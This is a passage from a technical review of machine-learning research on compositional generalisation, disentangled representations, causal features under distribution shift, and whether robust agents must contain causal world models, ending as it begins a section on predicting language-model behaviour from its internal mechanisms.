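The networks could redraw the withheld ellipses, but not the withheld squares or shapes in a half of the image where none had appeared during training. More disentangled networks did no better. When given a square on the right, the networks tended to draw a different shape in the correct place, one that had appeared there in training. They may have succeeded with ellipses only because the withheld images closely resembled the training images.

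None of the encoders had perfectly disentangled the factors, so Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true value of every factor. The decoder's average error was lower, but it still could not draw the withheld squares.

They also tried a task that seemed to require representing the factors separately. The network received two images and had to change one property of the first, such as its shape, to match the second. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

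| Withheld from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small block of combinations | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Every image with a certain pairing of values | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Part of one factor's range | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The network that failed on the withheld pairings was also less disentangled, so this table alone can't rule out poor disentanglement as the cause. A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to ruling it out. It examined networks whose learned numbers matched the true factors with scores typically above 0.95. These networks failed too, partly because the encoder's disentangled representation of familiar images did not extend correctly to the withheld combinations. The encoder gave those combinations the wrong numbers, often ones close to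 those of familiar combinations. Encoders trained directly to output the true factor values made the same kind of mistake.

The networks did succeed in redrawing some withheld combinations, such as new pairings of floor and wall colour. The floor and the wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn a separate rule for each. But shape and position jointly determine the value of each pixel, so the network must learn how they combine. Montero and colleagues concluded that disentangled networks had learned which factors vary, but not how the factors combine to produce an image.

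Other researchers disagree about whether disentanglement helps at all. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) trained a classifier to read factors from the encoder's output, so that a poor decoder could not affect the result. They adjusted accuracy so that guessing scores zero. With a β-VAE on dSprites, accuracy for shape fell from 82.35% on randomly chosen test images to 0.00% on new combinations of shape and size. On images of objects held by a robot arm, accuracy for size fell from 77.44% to 3.66%, but accuracy for shape hardly changed.

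Even so, Mahon and colleagues found that networks with higher disentanglement scores did better on new combinations of factors, with a correlation of up to 0.85 for a score of their own design. Much of this evidence comes from one dataset, because performance on the others was usually too poor to reveal a pattern. By contrast, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, found that a stronger push towards disentanglement made performance on new combinations worse. They trained simple models on the activations of different layers, using a few labelled examples, and the layers just before or after the disentangled one often gave better results than that layer itself. The value of disentanglement may therefore depend on how researchers measure it and which models they train on the representation.

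### When the correct variables are supplied

These disputes are hard to settle when a network has to learn the factors itself, because any failure could come from a flaw in what it learned. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by supplying the factors. The networks received two coordinates, *x* and *y*, through separate input units, so the input was disentangled by construction. They had to draw a blurred spot at that position in an otherwise empty square image.

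The training positions formed a square ring around a large missing region. Every value of *x* and every value of *y* occurred in training, but many pairs did not. In some experiments the missing region was in a corner instead. The researchers tried several ways to write the coordinates, including one unit per possible value and a single unit whose activation rose steadily with the coordinate. None was enough for the networks to generalise across the missing region. The networks drew spots well in the ring and sometimes a little way into the missing region, where a spot would overlap spots seen in training. Further in, they drew several spots at once.

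The extra spots have a pattern. A blurred spot is the product of two stripes. At column *u* and row *v* of the image, its brightness is

exp(−(u − x)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(v − y)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. The first term alone would draw a vertical stripe at *x*, and the second a horizontal stripe at *y*. Their product is bright only where the stripes cross, so a correct drawing has to match both coordinates at once.

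The networks instead combined training images that matched either coordinate. Liang and colleagues compared the similarities between the networks' drawings with this rule:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

Here κₓ is 1 if two inputs have the same *x* and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ is defined the same way for *y*. Suppose training included spots at (14, 3), (3, 14) and (3, 3), but not at (14, 14). K is 1 for the first two, which each share one coordinate with (14, 14), and 0 for (3, 3), which shares neither. Given (14, 14), a network that follows this rule blends images such as those for (14, 3) and (3, 14), which puts spots in the correct column and the correct row but not where they meet. The networks' actual drawings agreed well with the rule.

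To predict the extra spots, someone would have needed to know what the later layers did with the coordinates. Someone who knew only that the input carried separate coordinates would have wrongly predicted a single spot in the right place.

Liang and colleagues examined those layers by measuring how the activations changed when they moved *x* or *y* slightly. Let g_xx be the squared size of the change caused by moving *x*, g_yy the same for *y*, and g_xy the overlap between the two changes. Their factorisation score is

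1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

If *x* and *y* change the activations in perpendicular directions, the overlap is zero and the score is 1. If both have exactly the same effect, all three quantities are equal and the score is 0.5, the lowest possible value. The score fell with depth, as did the accuracy of linear probes for the coordinates. Later layers had mixed the coordinates, which had entered the network separately. The layers also stretched and compressed the space of positions unevenly, especially in the missing region.

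The researchers argue that the network has to map a full square of possible coordinates onto a set of training images with a hole in it. The layers bend the coordinates to fit those images, and nothing in training makes them keep *x* and *y* separate where there are no images.

Two changes repaired the failure, one of them to the architecture. Liang and colleagues gave each value of *x* and each value of *y* its own learned picture, the same size as the output image, and had the later layers work from these pictures. They also added penalties that favoured pictures built from a few simple, smooth patterns. The pictures then became stripes, and the network could draw spots in the missing region, even when that region was in a corner. Without the penalties, the new architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest error on new ones.

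The other repair changed only the training data. The researchers added images of single stripes, each showing one coordinate, with a placeholder value for the other. A network trained only on stripes drew both stripes, making a cross, when given a new pair of coordinates. After it also trained on a few ordinary spots from outside the missing region, it learned to keep only the point where the stripes met. Its early layers responded to stripes and its later layers to spots.

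Adding stripes to the training data greatly reduced the number of examples needed. For an image N pixels wide, a network trained on spots alone needed roughly N³ growth in examples to place 90% of its spots correctly. With 2N stripes and about 7N spots, the total grew only in proportion to N.

This is unusually clear evidence that a network can have the correct variables and still lack robustness. The coordinates were correct before and after each repair, and the improvement came from how later layers used them. But the task is very simple, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that their repairs will work everywhere. Making the stripe images also requires knowing what the factors are and showing each one by itself, which is easy for coordinates but much harder for the factors in ordinary photographs.

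### Why an encoder can fail on new combinations

The spot-drawing networks went from factors to images. A network that recognises images has to go the other way, and training gives it no more guidance about new combinations. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, analysed this problem for images containing several objects. They divide the encoder's output into slots, with each slot meant to describe one object. An autoencoder's usual training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average of

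‖f(g(x)) − x‖²

over the training images. Here *x* is an image, *g* the encoder and *f* the decoder. The loss is zero if decoding an image's slots always returns the same image, but only training images count towards it.

An encoder can fail on new combinations of objects even when the decoder is correct on every combination. Suppose an image has two pixels, each showing the brightness of one object, and the decoder copies its two slots into the two pixels. In every training image the objects happen to be equally bright, as in (0, 0) and (1, 1). One encoder copies each pixel into its own slot. Another writes the average of the two pixels into both slots. Both reconstruct every training image perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction loss, but they differ on the new image (1, 0). The first returns the correct slots, (1, 0), while the second returns (0.5, 0.5).

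Wiedemer and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a compositional consistency loss:

L_cons = E[‖g(f(z′)) − z′‖²]

The symbol E means an average, and z′ is a new combination of slots, made by encoding two training images and taking each slot at random from one or the other. The decoder turns z′ into an image, the encoder encodes that image, and the loss measures how far the result is from z′. In the example, mixing the slots of (0, 0) and (1, 1) can give z′ = (1, 0). The averaging encoder returns (0.5, 0.5), so its loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The copying encoder has a loss of zero. Training on both losses therefore favours the correct encoder without any real image of the new combination.

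This only works if the decoder draws new combinations correctly, because otherwise the encoder learns from faulty images. The decoder therefore needs a structure that carries over. Wiedemer and colleagues use an additive decoder:

f(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φ_K(z_K)

Each function φ renders one slot as a separate image, and the decoder adds these images together. A slot's image never depends on the other slots, so an object that the decoder has learned to render in one scene looks the same in every other scene.

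They prove that the slots of an autoencoder of this kind are identifiable on all combinations of the objects, including new ones, if both losses reach zero and some further conditions hold. The training data must show each object in every state it can take, though not every combination of objects, and the combinations shown must form a convex region. Each pixel may depend on only one object at a time, so objects can't overlap, and the pixels belonging to an object must share information. The decoder must also keep objects in separate pixels on the training images.

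The conditions exclude the cases where the earlier networks failed. Position and shape are properties of one object, so a square that never appears on the right has not been shown in every state. Treating *x* and *y* as separate slots would not help with the spot-drawing task either, because an additive decoder would add a picture for *x* to a picture for *y*. Adding two stripes can make a cross, but not a single spot where they meet.

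Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theory on Slot Attention, a widely used network that separates images into objects. The images showed two objects that never overlapped, and training included only a narrow band of combinations. The standard decoder isn't additive, because objects compete for each pixel. The standard network also starts from random slots each time, so processing the same image twice can give different results. The researchers changed these two features one at a time. They reported scores as R², where 1 is perfect.

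| Version of Slot Attention | Recovery of slots, new combinations | Reconstruction of images, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a fixed starting point | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All four versions scored 0.99 on familiar combinations, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. The additive decoder alone helped little because the encoder still failed. Most of the gain in recovering slots came with the consistency loss.

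### Search and replay

It might seem simpler to build the right structure into the encoder and do without a decoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, argue that this is much harder. For an additive decoder, the condition is that changing one slot never alters the effect of changing another:

∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0 for any two different slots k and l

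This condition is the same for every dataset, and a designer can build it into the decoder or penalise departures from it. Brady and colleagues also allow limited interactions between slots, which lead to similar conditions on higher derivatives. The matching condition for an encoder depends on the directions in which real images vary around each point, so a designer can't know what to enforce for combinations nobody has seen. The argument covers images produced the way the theory assumes, and Brady and colleagues acknowledge that strong occlusion, complex shadows and reflections may not fit.

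The paper describes two ways to use a decoder on new combinations of slots. In search, the encoder makes a first guess at the slots *z* for each new image *x*, and the computer then adjusts *z* step by step to reduce ‖x − f(z)‖², the squared difference between the image and the decoder's output *f(z)*. In the two-pixel example, search would start from the averaging encoder's guess of (0.5, 0.5) and move towards (1, 0), the only slots that reproduce the image. Replay instead trains the encoder on images that the decoder has drawn in advance from shuffled combinations of slots. The encoder learns to recover those slots using the consistency loss, with the decoder held fixed.

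The experiments used realistic computer-generated scenes of animals and withheld some combinations from training. A prediction counted as correct only if it named both animals and the background. Without search or replay, every method was at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations. Accuracy on new combinations depended heavily on what had been recombined.

| New combination | Encoders trained on labels | Encoder trained in an autoencoder |
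|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | Below 0.01% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 53.2% to 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 95.9% to 98.0% | 99.9% |

Pairs of animals were the easy case, much as floor and wall colours were for Montero and colleagues, because the animals never overlapped and the encoder could handle each one separately. But an animal and its background meet along the animal's outline, and the animal's texture changes the pixels that also show its shape.

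Replay raised the autoencoder's accuracy on new pairings of animal and background from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search improved it further. Replay was not possible for textures, because each slot held a whole animal and shuffling slots could not give an animal a new texture, but search improved accuracy on them too. Part of the gain from search may not come from the decoder, since Brady and colleagues also pushed the search towards slots that were easy for the label classifier to classify.

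The decoder did not have to meet the theoretical condition exactly. A more flexible decoder that still used slots reached 78.5% after replay. An ordinary decoder without slots started at similar accuracy to the structured one but gained much less from search. Some separation between the factors seems to matter in the decoder as well as in the representation, though the decoder need not rule out all interactions between them.

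The methods are also slow. Including the decoder increased the time for a small encoder's training step from about 55 milliseconds to 366 milliseconds for 32 images. Each search step took about 215 milliseconds, and a search could take up to 750 steps, or nearly three minutes for 32 images.

Encoders can also improve without a decoder if they first train on enough other images. In the same tests, encoders first trained on very large collections did well on new combinations of animals and backgrounds, and generally better than those with less earlier training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the encoders also differed in design and training method. The large collections may also have contained many of the pairings that were meant to be new in the test.

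The factors therefore have to stay separate, or combine in the right way, throughout the computation that uses them. A designer can encourage this by choosing a suitable decoder structure, including examples that isolate each factor, or training the network on recombined slots. A disentangled layer does not guarantee this, because the next layer can mix the factors again.

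## Does causal structure protect a network when its inputs change?

A network that represents an animal and its background in separate variables could still classify cows by the pasture, because separating the factors in an image does not determine which ones the network uses. Many researchers have proposed that networks should base their predictions on the causes of the outcome, because a cause should keep its influence when other conditions change.

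In this debate, "causal structure" can mean cause-and-effect relations in the world, such as the effect of smoking on the risk of diabetes. It can also mean cause-and-effect relations among a network's own parts, which researchers study with interchange interventions. The hope that causal structure will make a network robust concerns relations in the world. A person may know every causal relation inside a network that still predicts from a shortcut, as with the two-feature classifier.

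### The case for predicting from causes alone

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the usual argument before testing it. The argument assumes that the outcome Y arises in the same way everywhere:

Y = f(causes of Y) + noise

Assume that a distribution shift can change the features in any way and by any amount but does not change this equation, and that the available features include every direct cause of Y. Under these assumptions, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f, which uses the causes exactly as the equation does. This is called a minimax argument because f minimises the maximum error.

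Suppose, for example, that Y = 2x + noise, where x is the only cause of Y and z is an effect of Y. If a predictor gives z a weight of 0.5, a shift that sets z to 1,000 adds 500 to the prediction without changing Y. If it instead gives x a weight of 1.9 rather than 2, setting x to 1,000 produces an error of about 100. Both errors can be arbitrarily large because the shifts can be, and only a weight of 2 on x and 0 on z limits the error to the noise.

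This protection has a drawback that is easy to calculate in the two-feature example. Suppose the stable feature is a cause of the answer and the shortcut is an effect of the answer.

| Shortcut's agreement after the shift | Accuracy when following the shortcut | Accuracy with the stable feature alone | Best accuracy for someone who knows the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
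| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

If the shortcut's agreement can take any value, using the stable feature alone is the minimax choice. It guarantees 80% accuracy under every shift, and no classifier can beat 80% when the shortcut's agreement is 50%, because the shortcut then carries no information. But following the shortcut is more accurate whenever its agreement stays above 80%, and it would be the minimax choice if we knew that agreement would never fall below 85%. The minimax argument therefore supports relying on causes only when the possible shifts include severe ones.

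### A test on sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tabular, with each row describing a case, such as a person, through named features. They trained predictors on some domains, meaning groups or settings that supply different data, and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups.

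The features were named (the diabetes task had 25), so the researchers could consult published studies, government institutions and a medical practitioner about what causes what. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it has no plausible effect on the outcome.

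| Group in the diabetes task | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, former smoking |
| Arguably causal, including the causal ones | 17 | Obesity, diet, physical activity |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

They trained about 42,000 models in total, applying a range of standard methods, from decision trees to neural networks, to each set of features. They chose among the models using only data from the training domains.

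On all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. Predictors that used the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well on every task as those that used the narrower causal set. On seven tasks, predictors that used only the causal features did little more than give the most common answer every time.

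The drop in accuracy from the original domain to a new one was generally no smaller with causal features than with all features. On seven tasks, it was significantly smaller with all features. Causal features clearly had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the most common answer. On 15 tasks, the drop with all features was indistinguishable from the drop with the arguably causal ones.

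Anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, were also useful. On all five tasks that had them, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domains. Used alone, however, they predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains.

The researchers could have misjudged which features are causes, so they removed each causal feature in turn, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. These checks required another 468,000 models. The only exception to the main result was the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in new domains rose when the models' inputs left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. But that skill is one of the clearest causes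 in the study, so the exception doesn't support using causal predictors.

Algorithms that search for causes in the data usually found none, and no set of causes they found did better than using all the features. One algorithm selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

### Were the shifts too mild?

According to the minimax argument, relying on causal features protects a network against the worst shift in a large class, but natural differences between groups of people may be far from the worst. Nastl and Hardt accept that their results don't contradict this theory. In their experiments on artificial data, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was strong.

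Artificially reversing a correlation produces the failures that the theory predicts. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which shape determines the label and colour is only correlated with it. Colour agreed with the label in 98% of training examples, and this relationship was completely reversed after training. An ordinarily trained model then scored 14%, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85%.

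When domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, there is much less reason to discard features. If people with the same features have the same chance of diabetes everywhere, the same prediction rule is best in every domain. Nastl and Hardt suggest that something close to this may hold in typical tabular data, where standard methods often come near the best possible accuracy.

Mild shifts explain why predictors using all features can be more accurate in a new domain, but not why the causal predictors often lost more accuracy. In the two-feature example, the stable feature stays 80% accurate after every shift. One possible reason for the larger losses is that the effects of causes also vary between places. Nastl and Hardt mention evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Another reason applies to the models that nearly always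 gave the most common answer, since their accuracy depends on how common that answer is.

The study therefore provides strong evidence about ordinary shifts in data about people but only weak evidence about reversals. Nastl and Hardt point to two medical problems where causal methods may do better: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

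*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how the size of a shift matters. It considers linear prediction with plenty of training data and a small labelled sample from the new domain. Causal knowledge provides a short list of feature sets that may stay reliable. For example, to predict skin cancer in a population with different skin tones, one could use only the causes, or the causes plus a symptom that may look the same in both populations. One then has to use the labelled sample to choose between them.

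With M candidates and n labelled examples, this works if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(M)/n and the training data determine each candidate well enough. When the gap is smaller, no method can reliably benefit from the list. Larger shifts in the underlying mechanisms produce larger gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. Kostin and colleagues also show that a symptom can be worth keeping, because predicting from causes alone may discard a feature that has not changed.

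### Learning what stays the same

In photographs and text, nobody can specify the causal features for the network. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the coloured digits, is meant to find them by comparing training domains. It trains a network to produce a representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain.

In the coloured digits example, this requirement can single out shape. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. By the log-odds rule, the best weight for colour alone is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the first domain and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, so its best weight is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in each. A representation that keeps shape and discards colour therefore meets the requirement.

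However, a feature can be invariant without being a cause. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) notes that backgrounds or image-processing artefacts may be the same in every training domain yet have little or nothing to do with the label. If the cows in every training domain stood in green pasture, comparing domains would not reveal that a network was using the pasture to recognise them.

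The large DomainBed comparison, reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, made the field much less optimistic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven collections of images. The baseline was ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. They tested on each domain in turn and tried three ways of choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty.

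| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, coloured digits | Invariant risk minimisation, coloured digits | Ordinary training, all seven | Invariant risk minimisation, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

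No method's average accuracy beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point, however the researchers chose the settings. Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test domain. The method could find a much better classifier, but nobody could have recognised it from the training domains alone. The two-feature example has the same difficulty, because the right edit depends on knowing which feature will fail.

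Nastl and Hardt found much the same on the tabular tasks. They could run invariant risk minimisation and several related methods on eight of their tasks, and none of these methods improved on standard models trained with the arguably causal features.

### What has changed since DomainBed

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why these methods disappoint. The training domains usually don't determine which features are invariant, and even the invariant features may predict the outcome poorly in the new domain. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, add that the training penalties can destroy useful information. To succeed in every domain, a network must at least be optimal in the training domains, and its representation must keep all the information the input contains about the causal factors. A penalty that makes the domains look alike can prevent both.

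Vuong and colleagues use this to explain why some ensembles have beaten ordinary training by a large margin without any attempt to identify causes. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, or averages the weights from several points in training. In their account, ensembles retain more of the information that a new domain may require.

The type of shortcut also matters. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), invariance methods are most likely to work when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot between domains, as colour does. They are less suited to the subtler, more complicated shifts in DomainBed. Even on coloured digits, their advantage can be small. With 500 training images, invariant risk minimisation scored 72.0% after the shift, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0% and 90.0%.

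*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, October 2026) reports a more positive result. It starts from the observation that different causal structures require different properties to stay constant across domains. If a disease causes the symptoms, patients with the same diagnosis should have the same distribution of symptoms in every hospital. If the features cause the outcome, the probability of the outcome given those features should be the same everywhere. When hidden factors also affect the outcome, a third condition can apply, that the representation as a whole has the same distribution in every domain. Enforcing the wrong condition can remove the features that predict the outcome.

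The method measures how badly the representation violates each of the three conditions. It then weights condition k in proportion to exp(−βVₖ), where Vₖ is the size of the violation and β controls how strongly it favours the smallest violation. Training therefore concentrates on whichever condition the data can most nearly satisfy. On artificial data with 5,000 examples, the method identified the correct structure in at least 95% of runs. It also did best on three image datasets from DomainBed.

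| Image collection | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Behnam and Wang's method | Ordinary training in the 2020 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 85.7% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% | 67.5% |

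The gains are consistent, but they come from an unusual setting. Behnam and Wang froze most of the network's weights, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained all the weights of a larger network and got much higher scores on two of the three collections. In one test with all of the smaller network's weights trained, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty's strength by its accuracy in the test domain, an advantage unavailable to ordinary training, which has no such penalty. On the coloured digits, their method raised accuracy from 27.2% to 45.2%, still below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

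Another approach is to state assumptions about the shift explicitly. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a diagram that marks which causal mechanisms may change, then seeks the classifier with the best worst-case performance among the shifts the diagram permits. This approach still depends on someone drawing the diagram correctly.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

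So far the question has been whether causal knowledge leads to robustness. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result in the other direction, from robustness to causal knowledge. Here, an agent is any system that makes decisions to obtain a payoff, such as a classifier that is rewarded for correct answers. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best achievable average.

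The theorem concerns shifts made of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable according to a rule that looks only at that variable, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant. A mixture applies one such intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time. Suppose that an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. Its decisions under those shifts are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. For each variable v that affects the payoff, directly or indirectly, the model's probabilities satisfy

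|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where P is the true probability and P′ the reconstructed one. The error limit γ(δ) is zero when the agent is optimal, and for small regret it grows in proportion to δ. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links if the agent is not optimal.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its payoff. Classification qualifies, but moving a robot through a room does not.
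- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- The set of variables includes all their common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and whoever reconstructs the model knows the payoff for each decision.

The result also excludes rare coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not the average payoff of any decision.

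The proof's main idea is to find the exact shift at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly saying whether the grass is wet, and we want to know the chance p that turning on the sprinkler wets it. Someone turns on the sprinkler every day. On a fraction q of days they leave the grass alone, and on the rest they also dry it. The agent knows q but not which kind of day it is.

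The chance of wet grass is then q × p. An optimal agent answers "dry" when this is below 0.5 and "wet" when it is above. If its answer changes at q = 0.625, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8. We have recovered p, a causal probability, from an agent that only answers "wet" or "dry".

We can repeat this with the sprinkler off. If we then find that the chance of wet grass is 0.2, the sprinkler must affect the grass. The full proof works backwards in this way from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, then to the causes of those. An imperfect agent gives a less exact result. If its regret can be up to 0.05 points, a change in its answer at q = 0.625 shows only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84.

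The theorem is consistent with the results on tabular data because it sets a much higher standard of robustness. A minimax predictor uses one fixed rule that gets a moderate score under every shift, whereas the agent in the theorem must be nearly optimal for each shift separately. In the two-feature example, a classifier that uses only the stable feature has a regret of 10 percentage points when the shortcut's agreement falls to 10%, and 15 points when agreement stays at 95%. None of the predictors that Nastl and Hardt tested had to perform well across such a wide class of shifts.

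Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out a low-regret policy for any shift of this kind. Together, the two results show that the information in an accurate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for this demanding form of robustness. So if the training data is not enough to determine whether a disease causes a symptom or the reverse, no training method can guarantee near-optimal decisions under all these shifts.

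### Agents that pursue long-term goals

The first theorem does not cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study such agents in *General agents contain world models*, asking what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment with fixed dynamics. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model is a set of estimates for P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

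A goal may contain a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate. The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible sequences and observes which one it pursues. Its action reveals which sequence is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together determine the environment's probabilities. The error in each estimate is at most

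√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit is about 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for goals with 501. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate information about its environment.

Richens and colleagues prove that this does not apply to agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even though its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, however likely that is.

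They also tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. A successor, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or act partly at random, though random agents yield less accurate models.

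This second kind of world model contains less causal information than the first theorem requires. To plan, an agent needs to predict the next state as a whole, but it doesn't need to know which of two variables in that state causes the other. It needs that causal knowledge if it must adapt when someone intervenes on one of the variables.

### A model in the behaviour may not be visible in the network

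Richens and Everitt describe their result as showing that there is no robust control without "understanding". They use "control" to mean an agent's control over its environment, and "understanding" to mean the agent's own information about that environment. Whether a person understands the agent's internals or can change its behaviour is a separate question.

Both theorems show that the model can be recovered from the agent's decisions, without examining its activations. The sprinkler agent could store the number 0.625 and answer "wet" whenever q is larger. An observer can calculate from this that p = 0.8, but the agent need not have an internal variable for that probability or for the sprinkler's effect. An agent that looked up the right decision for every shift in a large table would also meet the theorem's conditions. Interpretability researchers may therefore find no recognisable causal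 model inside a network that meets them.

Recovering the causal model also doesn't provide independent evidence that an agent is robust, because the proofs assume low regret. Anyone who has checked the agent's decisions across enough shifts to justify that assumption has already observed that the agent is robust.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model, for example to plan. The converse result proves only that a good policy can be calculated from a causal model, and a network may never perform that calculation. A network can learn an accurate world model and still plan badly. The bird classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues examined had a simpler version of this problem, since they could recognise the birds but relied more on the background.

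## Can knowledge of a network's internals predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

The two-feature classifier's behaviour was easy to predict because its whole rule lay in two weights. Nobody can read a language model that way, but researchers can study how it handles familiar inputs and use what they find to predict how it will handle unfamiliar ones. Two research groups have done this successfully, though they disagree about what one needs to know to make the prediction. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used variables that cause the model's answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used attention patterns that need not cause the behaviour they predict and sometimes work against it.

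### Forecasting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They forecast whether each of its answers would be correct, on five tasks:

- Names: as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the model has to name the person who receives an object.
- Prices: the model says whether an item's price lies between two limits.
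- Cities: the model names the country a city is in.
- Exam questions: the model picks an option in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- Withheld knowledge: the model has instructions to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, so when it gets a passage from one of the books, the correct response is not to identify it.

Earlier interpretability research had proposed a causal model of how networks solve each task. Huang and colleagues changed the prompts for each task in two ways without changing the task itself, for example by adding typing errors or using names in another language. They looked for changes that made the model less accurate. The new prompts therefore differ from those on which they had studied the model, but may not differ from its training data, which they could not inspect.

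Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still computes the variable it relied on for familiar inputs. It works as follows on the names task.

1. **Find the variable on familiar inputs.** The researchers start with sentences that contain common American names and that the model completes correctly. The variable to find is the answer's position, first or second. A linear alignment map, trained on 10,000 interchange interventions, locates the activations that carry this variable.
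2. **Run the model on the new input.** Suppose the new sentence has two Chinese poets, Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu, working at a school, and Li Qingzhao decides to give a computer away. The model answers "Ouyang Xiu", the second person named. The researchers record the activations that should carry "second".
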